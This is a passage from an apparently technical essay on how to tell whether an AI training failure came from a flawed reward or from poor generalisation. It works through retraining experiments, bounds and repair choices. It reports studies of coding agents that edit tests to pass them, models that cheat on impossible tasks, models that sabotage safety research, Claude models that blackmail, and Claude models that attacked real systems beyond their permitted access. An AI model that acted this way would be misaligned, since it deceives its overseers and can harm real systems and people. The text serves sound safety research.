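The causal definition depends on whether a better reward would have prevented the reward-seeking. If every reward was already correct, there was nothing to fix, and the model's inductive bias must have favoured approval over the intended goal. If the reward was flawed, pursuing the intended goal earned less than pursuing approval, and the flaw may have caused the reward-seeking. The increase in gpt-oss-120b's gap from 33 to 86 points seems to support this second explanation, but it only compares the model before and after training. Reinforcement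 learning on the same tasks, with tests that the model could not edit, might also have increased the gap. Without that training run, we can't tell how much of the increase the faulty reward caused.

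## Retraining with a changed reward or changed data

Under the causal definition, a failure is objective misspecification if better training rewards would have prevented it. The direct test is to retrain the system with a better reward and see whether it still fails. Investigators should also vary the training data, because a narrow range of training situations may have caused the failure, alone or in combination with the reward.

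### Two changes, four kinds of run

Suppose a coding agent edits failing tests instead of fixing its code in 80 percent of trial tasks, all of which come from large software projects. Its developers suspect two causes. The reward counted a test as passed even if the agent had edited it, and the training data contained only short exercises. They write a corrected reward that gives nothing for edited tests and assemble a broader set of tasks that includes large projects. They then train the agent from the same starting model under each of the four combinations of reward and data, and measure how often it edits tests in the trial tasks.

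| | Narrow data | Broad data |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | 80% | 60% |
| Corrected reward | 50% | 5% |

The effect of correcting the reward depends on the data. Correcting it reduces failure by 30 points on narrow data and 55 points on broad data. Broadening the data reduces failure by 20 points under the flawed reward and 45 points under the corrected one. Making both changes reduces failure by 75 points, compared with the 50 expected from adding their separate effects. The extra 25 points are an interaction between the two changes.

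One way to get a single number for each cause is to average its effect over the two possible orders of the changes. If the developers correct the reward first, the reward accounts for 30 points and the data for the next 45. If they broaden the data first, the data accounts for 20 points and the reward for the next 55. The averages are 42.5 points for the reward and 32.5 for the data, which add up to 75. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It divides the interaction equally between the two causes, but nothing in the experiment supports an equal split over any other.

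The four rates are therefore more useful than the averages. A team that can make only one repair should correct the reward, because that leaves a failure rate of 50 percent, compared with 60 percent for broadening the data. A team that has already broadened its data can expect correcting the reward to lower the failure rate by 55 points, rather than the average of 42.5. We can't tell from the rates which individual failures the flawed reward caused, but we can put bounds on the share it caused.

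The familiar examples are at the extremes of this table. Changing the reward should be the only change that matters for the boat, while only changing the data should matter for CoinRun, where the reward was right from the start.

If the corridor agent with the right-end reward learns only from the points it receives, neither switching to the coin reward nor scattering the coins would prevent the failure alone, but doing both would. Averaging would credit each change with half of the improvement, although neither produces any improvement by itself.

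### Variation between random seeds

Each rate in the table should be an average over several training runs that differ only in their random seeds. Otherwise a difference between two cells may be due to chance variation between runs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2020 study of production-grade systems, made this problem widely known. The researchers varied details such as the random seed in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The models performed equally well on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, which measure how a model responds to particular changes in its inputs.

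This variation between seeds helps with diagnosis. If the new situations were simply harder, every model should get worse by a similar amount. If the models differ instead, the training data did not fully determine how they behave in those situations, and chance played a part. If some seeds produce a coding agent that edits tests and others don't, and all of them earned the same reward in training, that is evidence of goal misgeneralization.

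A flawed reward can also produce mixed results across seeds, for example if only some runs discovered that editing the tests raises their score. Training scores can help identify this case, because the agents that edit tests would have scored higher in training than the others. If every run fails in the same way, the result is harder to interpret. The reward may favour the failure, or the inductive bias may be strong enough to push every run towards it.

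Variation between seeds also determines how many runs the developers need. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations based on medical-imaging results to show that this variation raises the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another. If failure rates in the coding example vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the developers train three agents in each of the four cells, a 95 percent confidence interval for the combined effect of 75 points would run from about 59 to 91. The interval for the interaction of 25 points would be wider, from about 2 to 48, because that estimate combines the errors of all four cells. Testing each agent on more tasks would not narrow these intervals much, because the uncertainty comes from having so few agents.

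### When a new reward also changes the data

The rain that identified the demand curve in the berry market is what economists call an instrument. It must affect purchases only through the price, a requirement known as the exclusion condition. For retraining, the corresponding condition is that changing the reward affects the agent's behaviour only through the scores the agent receives.

Reinforcement learning breaks this condition because the agent's actions help determine which situations it trains on. Suppose OpenAI had retrained its boat with a reward for progress along the course. The original boat learned to stay in the lagoon, but the new one would spend its training going round the track. It would receive different scores and also encounter bends and other boats that the original rarely met. If it then did better on an unfamiliar course, either the different scores or the added experience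 could be the reason.

In the earlier notation, the trained policy is L(r, D), with learner L, reward r and training situations D. In reinforcement learning, D depends on r, so the original policy is L(r, D(r)). Retraining with a corrected reward r′ gives L(r′, D(r′)), which changes both the reward and the situations. To isolate the effect of the scores, the developers need L(r′, D(r)), the policy trained with the corrected reward in the original situations.

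They can approximate it by relabelling, which means saving the rollouts from the original run, scoring them again with the corrected reward, and training a new agent on those rollouts alone. They also need a comparison agent trained the same way on the original scores, because learning from saved rollouts may itself change behaviour. Suppose the comparison agent edits tests in 80 percent of trial tasks, like the original, and the relabelled agent does so in 65 percent. Correcting the reward on narrow data reduced failures by 30 percentage points. About 15 of those points would then be due to the changed scores alone, and the other 15 to the different situations that the retrained agent reached.

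Relabelling saved rollouts with a corrected reward cannot add experience that the original agent never had. If every rollout shows the boat circling the lagoon, they will all score badly. The new agent may learn that circling is a poor choice, but it has no example of a boat finishing the race.

Developers need this separation only when they want to know how much of the failure the scores themselves caused. If they are just choosing a repair, the full effect is what matters, because deploying the corrected reward will also change which situations the agent trains on.

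An agent may also learn little of anything if it very rarely receives the corrected reward, and an agent that can barely code may edit fewer tests for that reason alone. The developers should therefore check ordinary coding ability in all four cells. Changes in the situations the model encounters are a smaller problem when a language model answers separate questions, because the list of questions stays the same whatever the model writes. Supervised fine-tuning avoids these changes altogether, since the model imitates a fixed set of answers.

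### How much variety is enough

A team might broaden its data, see the same failure, and wrongly conclude that the data did not contribute to it, because the added data may have contained too few distinguishing levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves two theorems about this problem.

The first concerns standard training, which optimises for the highest average score. Scores run from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose training may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and does badly when distinguishing levels become common.

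For example, suppose that distinguishing levels make up 1 percent of training and the optimisation is accurate to within 0.02. A policy that pursues the proxy earns the best possible score in the other 99 percent of levels. Even if it scores 0 in every distinguishing level, it loses at most 0.01 on average, within the permitted 0.02. Now suppose that 90 percent of levels in deployment are distinguishing, and that a policy can lose more than 0.5 in each of them by pursuing the proxy. The theorem then guarantees that some acceptable policy loses more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average in deployment.

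The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, not that it will. Which acceptable policy training produces depends on the inductive bias, which the theorem does not model.

The second theorem concerns a different training objective based on regret, the gap between a policy's score in a level and the best score possible there. An adversary chooses the mix of levels that gives the policy the highest average regret, and the objective is to minimize that regret. A perfect policy has no regret in any level, so a policy within 0.02 of the optimum has an average regret of at most 0.02 under any mix, including the one in deployment. The proxy policy is not within 0.02 of the optimum, because the adversary can choose only distinguishing levels, where the policy loses more than 0.5.

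The researchers tested both kinds of training in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent. In the first world, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Standard training needed about 10 percent of distinguishing levels in the corner and key worlds, but only about 1 percent in the dish world.

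The regret-based methods approximated the adversary by replaying the levels where the mouse's regret was highest. In the corner world, all of them produced mice that sought the cheese when only 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method also edited levels to create similar ones and could calculate the best possible score in each. It worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

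That calculation is rarely possible outside small games. When the same method instead estimated the best possible score from the highest score observed, it did worse than standard training in the key world. High scores were rare in that world's distinguishing levels, so the method underestimated the mouse's regret on those levels and neglected them.

The theorems also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels. Suppose it mistakenly rewards the mouse for reaching the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. A mouse that goes to the cheese then has high regret under the faulty reward, so the adversary will find those levels and training will remove the cheese-seeking. Regret-based training can therefore prevent goal misgeneralization, but it can also entrench objective misspecification, because it reinforces whatever the reward favours in rare cases. This makes it useful for diagnosis,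 since a competent failure that survives it is more likely to come from the reward.

### Changing the data under a correct reward

Mishra and colleagues varied only the data, by shuffling the positions of the correct answers in one training set and leaving them all at option A in the other. They used three random seeds.

The effect of the data depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.1-8B scored 82 percent on new questions after training on shuffled answers, but 31 percent after training with the answer always at A. Its rate of choosing A rose from 26 to 94 percent. The larger Qwen2.5 models remained accurate. A two-by-two experiment on one model may therefore be weak evidence about another, even when the reward and data are identical.

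The habit of choosing A also appeared on questions unlike those in training. In a small sample of 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 27 percent of the time after shuffled training and 77 percent after biased training.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for 200 more steps on shuffled answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of answers with correct reasoning but a wrong choice fell from 66 percent to under 1 percent, as judged by a language model. Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered less well. In two of its three runs, it still chose A on about 84 percent of the MMLU questions and picked the harmful career option in 70 percent of samples when that option was A.

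Continuing to train the finished model on the new data takes less compute than retraining from scratch, which will appeal to developers of large models. However, this tests whether the new data can remove the failure, rather than whether they would have prevented it. If the failure persists, training on those data from the start might still have prevented it, as it did for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Changing the reward on the same data

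Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, changed the reward but kept the maze game's training levels, where the cheese lies near the upper right corner. One agent trained throughout with the ordinary reward for reaching the cheese. They paused a second agent's training two thirds of the way through and recorded its behaviour in mazes with the cheese in random places. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the better run in each pair of recordings, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. The second agent then finished training in the original mazes, with the reward model replacing the ordinary reward.

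Both agents were trained with the cheese confined to a region of the maze, whose size varied, and then tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The second agent did better for seven region sizes, and the two did about equally well for three others. One of those three was the smallest region, where the cheese was always in the corner. Because reaching the cheese then always meant reaching the corner, the new reward could do little to favour one over the other.

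The ordinary reward in this experiment was correct, yet replacing it reduced the failure. A successful change of reward therefore doesn't prove that the old reward was wrong, because the new one may have compensated for a bad generalization, in this case by penalising trips to the corner. An investigator can blame the reward only if an audit finds an error in it and retraining with that error corrected prevents the failure.

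In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI ran a much larger experiment to test whether rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction would improve behaviour elsewhere. They replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that tested these traits, and rewarded good behaviour in them. They also trained a baseline model from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing power, on only the usual data. The new model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

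The first comparison changed both the data and the reward, so Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a third model on the new conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions.

| Conversations in the final 5 percent | What the reward favoured | Significant improvements over the baseline, on ten evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual aims | (baseline) |
| New | General helpfulness | 0 |
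| New | Beneficial traits | 7 |

The new conversations achieved little without the new reward. The table lacks a fourth row for a model trained on the usual data with a reward for beneficial traits, so we can't tell whether the reward would work without the new conversations, or calculate average credits like those in the coding example. The published error bars also cover only variation between test samples, not variation between training runs with different seeds.

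The trained model refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline. This could have explained the gains, because refusing more requests often makes a model look safer. But when the researchers compared only the questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

In another of their runs, the new conversations were all about health. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can succeed only by cheating, the score for honest behaviour rose from 13.6 to 40.0 percent, although the new rewards had nothing to do with code. Here too, a successful repair is weak evidence about the cause, because the baseline's cheating may have come from a faulty coding reward even though a reward for good medical advice reduced it.

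Developers can test whether a particular flaw caused a failure by correcting only that flaw and retraining. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests such a test. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave models information about ways to cheat, then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rewards they could exploit. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began trying to sabotage safety research. The timing suggests that the rewarded cheating led to the sabotage, but other things also change as training proceeds. A matching run without loopholes would separate these explanations.

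*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes this kind of control. Its researchers built a training environment from 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. A model could earn reward by ending the program before the tests ran, or by copying the expected outputs into its code. The researchers also trained models in a version with every loophole closed. *Steering RL Training*, which compares ways to prevent cheating, also includes a baseline trained without the loophole.

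### Changing the instructions

Some experiments keep a flawed set of answers and change only the instructions that accompany them. In inoculation prompting, developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, fine-tune the model on the same answers, and remove the request afterwards. For example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picked up both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English, often still in capitals.

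They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Their controls support part of this explanation. In a related experiment on code with security flaws, a prompt that described the flaws prevented the model from becoming broadly malicious, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention them had no such effect. The effect therefore depended on the meaning of the instruction, not just on a difference between the training prompt and the later one.

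A separate paper with the same title tested the method in four settings, with at least five training runs for most results. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on the following examples:

- coding answers that worked only on the test shown in the prompt
- restaurant reviews in which every mention of ambience came with a high rating
- mathematics conversations in which the user was always right and the model always agreed
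- persuasive but abusive replies from an internet forum.

Wichers and colleagues describe the training data in all four settings as flawed, but the flaws are of two kinds. The coding answers and the abusive replies were bad, which corresponds to objective misspecification. The ratings and the replies agreeing with the user were correct in every example, but the model could learn a proxy, such as "agree with the user", that fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. This corresponds to goal misgeneralization. Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings, so we can't infer from its success which kind of failure a model had.

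It is also unclear which side of the two-by-two table the method changes. It keeps the answers the same and changes the prompts, which looks like a change to the data but can also change which answers are right. For example, if a prompt asks for code that passes only one test, then code that passes only that test is the right answer. Wichers and colleagues describe the method as changing the instructions to fit the training signal instead of the reverse. An investigator should report it as a third kind of change.

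The effect can depend on the exact wording of the instruction. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct greatly reduced its later flattery, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training on the coding answers and the abusive replies.

Retraining can also hide a failure from the test that is meant to detect it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation prompt and tested it under various system prompts. The model still gave misaligned answers under some of these prompts, including harmless ones. A test with a single neutral prompt could have shown a low failure rate and led developers to overestimate how much the inoculation prompt had helped. Developers should therefore test every cell of a retraining experiment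 under the same wide range of prompts.

### Changing the reasoning behind correct answers

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* kept the honest training answers fixed and varied the instructions. Before this training, a request to pass even incorrect tests made GPT-4o-mini cheat in 28 percent of its answers. Training the model on its honest answers made it cheat more when that request was removed from the training prompts, but less when the request was kept.

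Training on the same honest answers without the request did not increase cheating in every model. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less than before. But every model tested cheated more after training without the request than after training with it.

Half of the training examples discussed the tests, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, which supports the suggestion that the reasoning was the cause. Training on the final code alone would check this explanation, and one of the researchers agreed in the discussion that this would be valuable.

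The result does not fit neatly into the two-by-two table. The paper argues that it isn't goal misgeneralization, because the training and test tasks came from the same distribution. The training signal was perfect if only the model's final answers are considered. But it repeatedly reinforced thoughts about cheating, so the failure is objective misspecification if the model's reasoning is considered too. A team planning a run with a "corrected reward" therefore has to decide beforehand whether the correction covers the model's reasoning.

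Including reasoning in training data can help as well as harm. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that, in the study of blackmail by Claude models, training on good responses to ethical dilemmas cut the rate of blackmail on one test from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to 3 percent when the same responses also included the model's ethical deliberation. The two sets of responses differed in their reasoning but not in the actions chosen.

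A second comparison varied the situations in the training data. In one dataset, the model faced dilemmas much like those in the test. In the other, Kutasov and colleagues explain, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. The advice dataset produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens as the first dataset did with 85 million. Data can therefore be broad enough to improve the model's behaviour without resembling the situation in which the model failed.

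Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 percent of cases, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the same evaluation. That difference is weaker evidence about the cause than the smaller comparisons, because successive models differ in many ways.

These comparisons show that better examples can prevent blackmail. This fits Anthropic's conclusion that safety training had left a gap, but better examples might also have overcome a habit that bad rewards had encouraged. None of the comparisons tested this second explanation, because none changed the original rewards. To test it, Anthropic would have to repeat the original training without the suspect rewards and measure how often the new model resorted to blackmail.

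## Giving a range when the data do not fix an answer

Many investigators will have only some of the records and retraining runs that a full diagnosis requires. They can still determine which answers their evidence rules out and report the range that remains. Econometricians call this approach partial identification and the remaining range the identified set.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

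Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, calls the output of this approach a "menu of estimates", each resting on different assumptions. The researcher first finds every value that fits the data and a few assumptions that hardly anyone would dispute, then adds stronger assumptions and reports how far each one narrows the range. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains that this process may end in a single value, but its purpose is to show how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.

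Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Charles Manski, who began the systematic study of such ranges in 1989, calls the law of decreasing credibility. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticises researchers who report exact answers that their evidence can't support. Sometimes two groups do this and reach contradictory answers from different assumptions. After an AI failure, the team that wrote the reward and the team that assembled the training data could easily do the same. A range that follows from assumptions both teams accept at least gives them a common starting point.

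If the evidence supports only a wide range, a more precise figure must rest on an added assumption, and readers can then ask whether they believe that assumption. Critics usually complain that the ranges are too wide to use. Tamer quotes the economist Nerlove, who in 1965 called the lack of unique estimates the "fundamental defect" of an early study of this kind.

As the sample grows, an identified set stays the same size, whereas a confidence interval shrinks towards a point because it measures sampling error.

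### When some of the records are missing

Suppose a coding agent has failed 200 times in use, and its developers want to know how many of these failures involved behaviour that training had rewarded. They can match 120 of the failures to audited training episodes, and training had rewarded the behaviour in 90 of those. They have no matching episodes for the other 80 failures.

If training rewarded the behaviour in none of the 80 unmatched cases, the rewarded share is 90/200, or 45 percent. If training rewarded it in all of them, the share is 170/200, or 85 percent. In general, let q be the unknown rewarded share among the unmatched failures. Then

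rewarded share = (0.75 × 0.60) + (q × 0.40),

where 0.75 is the rewarded share among the matched failures, and 0.60 and 0.40 are the proportions matched and unmatched. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the range is as wide as the proportion of unmatched failures, which is 40 percentage points.

Developers who ignored the unmatched cases would report 90/120, or 75 percent. They would be assuming that the records are missing at random, so that training rewarded the behaviour equally often in matched and unmatched cases. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is doubtful here because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, which leaves more episodes for an auditor to find. Developers could make the weaker assumption that training rewarded the behaviour no more often in unmatched cases than in matched ones. This would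 lower the top of the range to 75 percent and leave the bottom at 45.

The developers should also separate failures whose training records are missing from those whose records are complete but don't contain the behaviour. Suppose they have the complete training log for 30 of the 80 unmatched failures, and the behaviour never appears in it. Training can't have rewarded something the agent never did, so these 30 count as unrewarded.

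| What the developers know or assume | Rewarded share |
|---|---|
| Only the 120 matched failures | 45–85% |
| Also that 30 of the unmatched behaviours never occurred in training | 45–70% |
| Instead, that training rewarded unmatched behaviour no more often than matched behaviour | 45–75% |
| Instead, that training rewarded both equally often | 75% |

Sometimes developers can narrow the range by comparing groups. Suppose they had divided the 200 failures at random between two auditors. The first matched 70 of 100 failures and found 60 of them rewarded, which gives a range of 60 to 90 percent. The second matched 50 of 100 and found 30 of them rewarded, for a range of 30 to 80 percent. Together they still have 120 matches and 90 rewarded cases, but random assignment makes it reasonable to assume that the true share is about the same in both groups. If so, it must lie in both ranges, between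 60 and 80 percent. Manski gives a similar example with three doctors whose patients have the same chance of survival. Molinari adds that if such ranges do not overlap, the assumption of equal shares must be wrong.

If the 200 failures are a random sample from a much larger set, sampling error widens the original range. A 95 percent confidence interval for the rewarded share would run from about 39 to 89 percent. Collecting 20,000 failures with the same proportions would narrow it only to about 44 to 85 percent. Matching more of the existing failures would help far more, since each new match among the 200 shortens the range by half a percentage point.

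### How many failures a correction would have prevented

A retraining experiment can also leave a range of possible answers. In the earlier example, the coding agent failed in 80 percent of tasks when trained with the flawed reward and in 50 percent when trained with the corrected one. The correction would therefore have prevented at least 30 of every 80 failures, or 37.5 percent.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study a quantity they call the probability of necessity. Here it is the probability that an agent that failed after training with the flawed reward would have succeeded with the corrected one. To find its limits, take 100 tasks and let c be the number in which the agent fails only with the corrected reward. The corrected reward produces 50 failures, so 50 − c tasks fail under both rewards. The flawed reward produces 80, so the number that fail only with the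 flawed reward is

80 − (50 − c) = 30 + c.

These are the failures that the correction would have prevented. With the flawed reward, the agent succeeds in only 20 tasks, so the correction can cause at most 20 new failures, and c lies between 0 and 20.

| Outcome, per 100 tasks | Fewest prevented | Most prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Fails under both rewards | 50 | 30 |
| Fails only with the flawed reward | 30 | 50 |
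| Fails only with the corrected reward | 0 | 20 |
| Succeeds under both rewards | 20 | 0 |
| Share of the 80 failures prevented | 37.5% | 62.5% |

If the correction never causes a failure, c is zero and the share is exactly 37.5 percent. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity.

Both columns of the table give failure rates of 80 and 50 percent, so even a perfect randomised experiment with unlimited runs could not distinguish the two columns. The experiment measures how often the agent fails under each reward, but because each run uses only one reward, it cannot show what would have happened in a particular failed run under the other.

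The difference matters for assigning responsibility. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure to a hazard more than doubled the risk of harm, because the hazard then probably caused any given case. The flawed reward multiplied the risk by only 1.6, so it fails this test. Yet as many as 62.5 percent of the failures may not have happened without it.

Developers have an advantage over doctors here, because they can give the same task to both agents. Suppose half of the tasks involve long files, and the failure rate falls from 100 to 20 percent on long files but rises from 60 to 80 percent on short ones. The overall rates are still 80 and 50 percent. The correction prevents 80 percent of failures on long files and between none and a third of those on short files. Together, the range is 50 to 62.5 percent, which rules out 37.5 percent. Kuroki (2012),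 in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower limits from background measurements of this kind. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so from partial knowledge of how the causes are connected.

Some of the range usually remains, because an agent may fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. Asking what would have happened in a particular run makes sense only if the investigator holds the background conditions fixed. For a trained agent, these include the random seed and the random choices it makes while writing text. The same seed can have different effects when the rewards differ, so the investigator has to say which conditions count as the same.

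Ordinary usage records can also help when an experiment alone is inconclusive. Tian and Pearl invent a drug trial in which 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. At the trial's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 deaths among those who avoided the drug account for all of these, so both users who died would have survived without it. The trial alone might suggest that the probability of this was only 12.5 percent for each user who died. A company that offers two versions of an agent could likewise combine a randomised trial with records of which version people chose for which tasks.

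Usage records without an experiment are much less informative. Suppose half of all released agents had the flawed reward and fail in 80 percent of tasks, and the other half had the corrected reward and fail in 50 percent. The companies that released them may also differ in their data and models. If nothing is known about how each agent would have done with the other reward, the flawed reward could raise the failure rate by as much as 65 percentage points or lower it by as much as 35. Molinari shows that without further assumptions, such a range always includes zero.

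### Which assumptions are credible for neural networks

Monotonicity, the assumption that a better reward would not cause failures, may not hold, because new versions of neural networks often get things wrong that the old version got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these errors negative flips and measures them as a share of all test cases. *MUSCLE* (2024) found them in many updates to language models, with rates above 60 percent in some cases. The rates were especially high for summaries, where even a small fall in a continuous score can count as a flip. On one multiple-choice test, replacing Phi 1.5 with Phi 2 raised accuracy from 70 to 78 percent, yet about 3 percent of answers went from right to wrong. Flips tended to be more common when the average gain was smaller. It is also hard to predict which answers will get worse, judging by the title of *No Universal Signal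 Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026).

These updates replaced whole models, so correcting one fault in a reward may cause fewer flips, but developers should measure the flips instead of assuming there are none. If n is the share of tasks in which only the corrected agent fails, the correction would have prevented a share of (0.30 + n)/0.80 of the original failures. If n is at most 5 percent, that share is between 37.5 and 43.75 percent. Developers can also retrain with the flawed reward and a new seed, and count the flips that occur with no change in reward. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) suggests another useful figure, the proportion of the new model's errors that the old model avoided. In the coding example, this could be from zero to 40 percent.

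The definition of failure also affects whether monotonicity is plausible. A corrected reward might never lead an agent to edit a test that it would otherwise have left alone, but it could still cause another fault. For example, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that training a model not to abandon correct answers under pressure can also make it less willing to correct wrong answers when someone supplies evidence. If both errors count as failures, the training prevents some failures but causes others, so monotonicity does not hold.

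A more defensible assumption is that tasks that are hard under one reward tend to be hard under the other. If failures under the two rewards were independent, 40 of every 100 tasks would fail under both, and the correction would have prevented half of the 80 original failures. If the failures overlap at least that much, the correction prevented between 37.5 and 50 percent of them. The example with long and short files would refute this assumption, because the corrected agent did worst on the tasks that were easier for the original agent.

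Under the score definition, the unknown is the reward that raters would have given in a new situation. Developers can narrow its range by assuming that similar behaviour gets similar scores. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and raters gave 0.2 to an agent that edited one test file. In use, the agent edits three. If each extra file changes the score by at most 0.1, the raters would have given between 0 and 0.4, which is low, so the failure is goal misgeneralization. If the agent edits six files, the score could be anywhere from 0 to 0.7, and this range is too wide to classify the failure.

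This assumption is reasonable for human raters judging cases close to those they have already seen. It is wrong for many rewards written in code, where one more passing test can move the score from 0 to 1. It is also risky for reward models, which can score unusual inputs far too high, because training pushes an agent towards those inputs. Manski calls reliance on untenable assumptions about unobserved cases "wishful extrapolation". Developers can guard against it by having raters score a few distant cases and checking whether the scores fall within the predicted limits.

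### Choosing a repair

Developers often have to choose a repair before they can narrow the range. Suppose the rewarded share of failures is between 45 and 85 percent. The developers assume that correcting the reward would prevent the rewarded failures and that broader data would prevent the rest. This is a strong assumption, because a bad reward in the records may not have caused the failure. They judge the burden of correcting the reward to be as bad as 20 failures per 100, and the burden of broadening the data to be as bad as 40. The table gives the failures prevented per 100, minus these amounts.

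| Repair | If the rewarded share is 45% | If it is 85% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the reward | 25 | 65 | 15 |
| Broaden the data | 15 | −25 | 90 |
| Do both | 40 | 40 | 25 |

A repair's regret is how much worse it does than the best available repair, just as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines a policy's regret relative to the best policy. For example, if the share is 45 percent, correcting only the reward gives 25 and making both repairs gives 40, so correcting only the reward has a regret of 15. The minimax-regret choice is the repair with the smallest worst-case regret, which here is correcting only the reward.

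A more cautious rule, maximin, is to choose the repair whose worst possible value is highest. Here that means doing both, which is worth 40 in either situation. Broadening the data alone is never the best choice, because doing both is worth more whatever the share. Developers who can defend a probability for each situation could instead choose the repair with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities.

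Narrowing the range can change the decision. With the two auditors' range of 60 to 80 percent, correcting the reward is at least as good as doing both at every possible value, so the choice no longer depends on the decision rule. With a range of 45 to 70 percent, the largest regret from doing both falls to 10, and doing both becomes the choice under minimax regret.

The choice also depends on which situations the developers put in the table. In the corridor example, preventing the failure would have required both changes. If the same could be true here, correcting only the reward could be worth −20 when making both changes is worth 40. The largest regret for correcting only the reward then rises to 60, and making both changes becomes the better choice. As Manski acknowledges, decision theory does not protect against possibilities that nobody has listed.

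Developers can sometimes split the risk by deploying two repaired versions. Suppose they cost the same, and version A prevents 45 to 85 percent of failures while version B prevents 30 to 60 percent. Using A everywhere has a largest regret of 15 points, because A might prevent 45 percent when B would have prevented 60. Manski gives a formula for the share that should go to B:

(60 − 45) / [(60 − 45) + (85 − 30)] = 15/70 ≈ 21%.

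This reduces the largest regret to about 12 points and lets the developers compare the two versions in use. It makes sense only when the total number of failures matters. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the developers should not give a fifth of their users the version they trust less.

A significance test is a poor substitute for these calculations. A team might keep its current reward unless an experiment shows a statistically significant benefit from changing it. Manski objects to the same practice in medicine, because the usual thresholds allow a higher chance of missing a good treatment than of adopting a useless one, and they do not account for how much harm each mistake would do.

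Researchers have also applied worst-case reasoning to learned goals. Skalse and colleagues ask whether all rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer to a question. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) ask how far apart the answers can be, and choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error. When the answer is a single number, this is the midpoint of the range.

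In their illustration, a simulated person called Alice assigns values to three kinds of object on a road. The task is to estimate how strongly she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true figure is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, leave a range of possible values from −0.62 to 1.02, so they do not determine which policy she prefers. Using the midpoint, 0.20, as the estimate limits the error to 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback, as most existing methods do, could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

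Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case error of the best answer the "uninformativeness" of the feedback. An investigator can use it to decide whether the evidence is good enough for a particular purpose or more is needed. Their algorithm covers only some kinds of question and was tried on a problem with 12 states. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is among the candidates. For simple ranges, though, the midpoint rule needs no algorithm. Developers who must give one figure for the rewarded share in the original example should give 65 percent, which can be wrong by at most 20 points. The 75 percent figure, which assumes that records are missing at random, could be wrong by 30 points.

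## A worked case from the cyber-test incidents of 2026

In four incidents that came to light in 2026, Claude models attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's attempt to find the cause. Anthropic found no definitive root cause, even though it had the full transcripts, the models, the training records and the means to retrain, which is more than most investigators will have.

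### The incidents and three explanations

In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

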